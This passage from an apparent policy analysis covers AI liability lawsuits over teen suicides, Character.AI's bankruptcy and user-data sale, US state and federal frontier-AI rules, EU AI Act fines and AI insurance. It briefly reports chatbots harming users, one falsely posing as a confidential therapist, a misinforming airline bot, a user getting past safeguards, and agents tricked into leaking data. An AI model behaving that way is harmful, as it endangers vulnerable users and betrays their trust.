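The lawsuits so far concern much smaller harms, mostly to people who used the product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots. She claimed the product was defective and the company had failed to warn users of the danger. She also sued Google, which had agreed two months earlier to pay Character.AI $2.7 billion in a deal to license its technology and hire its founders.

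Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage of the case. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and she kept Google in the case.

The companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026 and did not disclose the amounts. The families got compensation without years of appeals. But no higher court decided whether a chatbot is a product, and other developers can't tell from the settlements what a similar failure would cost them.

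Character.AI changed its product several times while the cases were under way. It added warnings and links to a suicide hotline in late 2024, then a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, an expensive change for a company with so many young users.

OpenAI also made changes after a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Adam had got around its safeguards. It introduced parental controls within about a month of the lawsuit. In November it faced seven more lawsuits, all filed on the same day.

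Both companies also faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and in October California passed a law that lets people harmed by unsafe ones sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But both companies announced some of their changes within days of being sued, which suggests that the lawsuits mattered too.

These families had saved conversations that showed which company's product was involved and what it had written. Most victims of identity theft lack comparable evidence, as would someone injured by a weapon that a stranger designed with AI. The AI's developer might have a record, but the victim would first have to know which developer to sue.

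When a business uses a chatbot to serve its customers, the business usually pays for the harm the chatbot causes them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, AI vendors often cap their liability by contract, which leaves their business customers exposed to other people's claims. Like Tsoy's travel agency, those business customers have a reason to demand a safer model, but only for harms that lead to claims against them.

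### Character.AI runs out of money

Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the company's court filings list assets and debts of $50–100 million each.

The lawsuits were only one cause of the company's bankruptcy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the settlements. A second article by Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the company had large legal fees and never earned enough to cover the cost of running its chatbots. A profitable company might have survived the same claims.

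Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offered all or nearly all of its assets for sale. Disney bid $20 million for some of its intellectual property. The opening bidder, a company formed one day before it was selected, offered $10 million for the app and its user data. The judge made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind that bidder, which won the auction in December with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI's announcement put the bid at over $32 million, which presumably includes something besides cash. The court still had to approve the sale.

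If Disney's offer also went through, the two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash. A single jury award of $100 million would have been more than twice that, and other creditors would have wanted a share. Much of Google's $2.7 billion had gone to Character.AI's shareholders, so the company no longer had that money to pay claims. It therefore made sense for Garcia to sue Google as well. A victim of a small company often has to sue a richer one that shared the blame, and many small developers have no backer like Google.

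The bankruptcy also created a new risk for the people the lawsuits were meant to protect. The data for sale covered about 21 million accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the opening deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, and 42 attorneys general tried to stop the sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, described a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep everything private. Character.AI later said that the buyer would not receive accounts or data from people under 18. That helps the minors, but creditors normally want a bankrupt company to sell its remaining assets for the highest price, and here those assets included adults' private conversations.

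### Three state laws

Lawsuits come after the harm, but three American states have also passed laws that tell large developers what to do beforehand. Two of these laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are quite similar.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Full duties apply to | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
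| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

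Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that may already be too high. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. For example, losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured, but an agent that only breaks into another company's computers might not count.

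The fines are tiny compared with the leading companies' revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so a developer that considered only the fine would rather pay it than delay a new model by an hour.

### What disclosure can do

Disclosure could still work by letting other people hold a careless developer to its published commitments. SB 53 lets California's attorney general fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's framework to accuse the company of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

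A published framework could also help victims in court, because a company that ignores its own rules looks careless. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they often know more than any auditor. Shoppers barely reacted to news of data breaches, so lawsuits and whistleblowing look more promising than relying on customers to read the reports. This also fits the finding that breach laws reduced identity theft more when companies had to notify a regulator.

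But a developer can write a vague framework, or weaken one later as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest state laws that mirror industry practice have passed while stricter ones have failed. The laws that passed are therefore better at stopping a leading developer from abandoning its existing precautions than at making it adopt new ones.

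### Washington prefers agreements

The United States has no federal law that sets safety duties for frontier developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can pre-empt one by replacing it with a national rule.

Several plans for doing so appeared in 2026:

- OpenAI proposed a federal framework on 2 June. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.
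- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that week. It would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The legal institute LawAI called it the best attempt so far, but wanted stronger federal powers and narrower limits on the states before Congress passed it.
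- In July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent checks on developers and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders against a developer when catastrophe was imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still overrides state protections and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

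Congress has not passed any of these. The administration instead chose a voluntary agreement, the White House accord that six companies signed in September. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Besides controls and audits, the accord covers board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

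Anthropic signed the accord but has asked for much more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and proposes letting the government block a dangerous model and impose fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. The rules would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic would support Congress overriding state safety laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as this proposal.

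### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act already ties fines to revenue. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in Europe have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

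The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand information from a company, order the company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with Anthropic's revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum for one violation that lasted a year would be $365 million, or two days' sales.

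Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. The code sets shorter deadlines for reporting worse incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

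A $2 billion fine is 20 times what the developer in the first example would willingly spend to remove its catastrophic risk. If the Commission were certain to detect a missing safeguard and impose the full fine, the developer would install it. If the chance were 5%, the expected fine would be $100 million, so the likelihood of enforcement matters as much as the maximum fine. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers AI, but it mostly helps individuals claim compensation for injury or property damage.

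### What insurers will cover

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, and Trout reports that in 2025 brokers expected these policies to pay for most AI accidents seen so far. Insurers are now clarifying whether they cover AI, often by refusing to. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for injuries, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

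Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money when companies can find cover, so Doyle has an interest in opposing exclusions, but his warning is reasonable because so much ordinary software now contains AI.

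Specialist policies fill some of the gap:

| Insurer | What it offers | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if a model performs worse than promised, sold since 2018 | The model's accuracy against agreed limits |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million for AI liability | The model's quality, before and during the policy |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million for failures of AI agents | An audit against its own standard, AIUC-1 |

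Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes the market for AI liability insurance as so small that every early seller can be named. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies and exclusions. Where an insurer had taken a visible position, it offered cover in 53% of cases and excluded the threat in 20%, and the rest were unclear. These figures probably overstate the protection on sale, because the paper relied mainly on insurers' public descriptions rather than their contracts.

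The new requirements mostly reach businesses that use AI and the firms that build products for them, where they could do some good. An agent is easy to trick into leaking data if it can read private files, read content from strangers and send messages outside the company. Removing any one of those abilities blocks this kind of theft. Leung and colleagues found no policy that explicitly covered or excluded agents with all three, so an insurer could spend less by requiring customers to remove one than by paying for the losses. But like customers' own demand, these requirements do little to encourage safeguards that protect third parties.

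Frontier developers have bought some insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than two days of Anthropic's current revenue. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the worst AI accidents.

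### Why catastrophes are hard to price

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes. If five developers operated for ten years without one, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 6% per developer each year. A fair price for $20 billion of cover could be anything up to $1.2 billion a year, and would be $2 million if the annual risk were 1 in 10,000. Developers also replace their models every few months, so insurers can infer little about the next model from a safe record with the old ones.

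Even an insurer that knew the risk was 1 in 10,000 would charge much more than $2 million. It would need access to $20 billion in case it had to pay, and if investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost would be $1 billion a year. Insurers usually reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. As with cyberattacks, this works less well for AI because one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers an insurer's combined losses from such a failure.

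### Do rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of regulation worry that only the largest companies can afford to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its sales on it, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%. A start-up with $20 million in revenue might give up. Fewer competitors would mean higher prices and perhaps less research, including safety research.

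The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The state laws impose their full duties only on developers with over $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also focuses on the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) criticised a California law on training data for covering start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies, and proposed exempting the first two groups. But revenue is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer with little revenue and a very capable model could do as much harm as a large company and would be less able to pay for the damage.

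Compulsory insurance would burden start-ups most, but their victims are also the least likely to be compensated. In the first table, other people bear almost all of the expected harm from a start-up worth $1 billion. Its potential victims are in effect insuring it for free, and compulsory insurance would remove the advantage this gives it over larger rivals. A flat charge that ignored how dangerous a company's models are would be much harder to defend.

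The other complaint is that rules slow useful work. Suppose a month's delay to a new model costs the public $10 billion in lost benefits. The delay would be worthwhile if it removed a 1-in-100 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which would save $100 billion on average, but not if it removed only a 1-in-10,000 chance, which would save $1 billion. The state laws mostly require documents that large developers already write, so they should cause little delay. A power to block models, like the one Anthropic proposes, could delay a model by months, and it would be hard to use well without a much better estimate of the danger.
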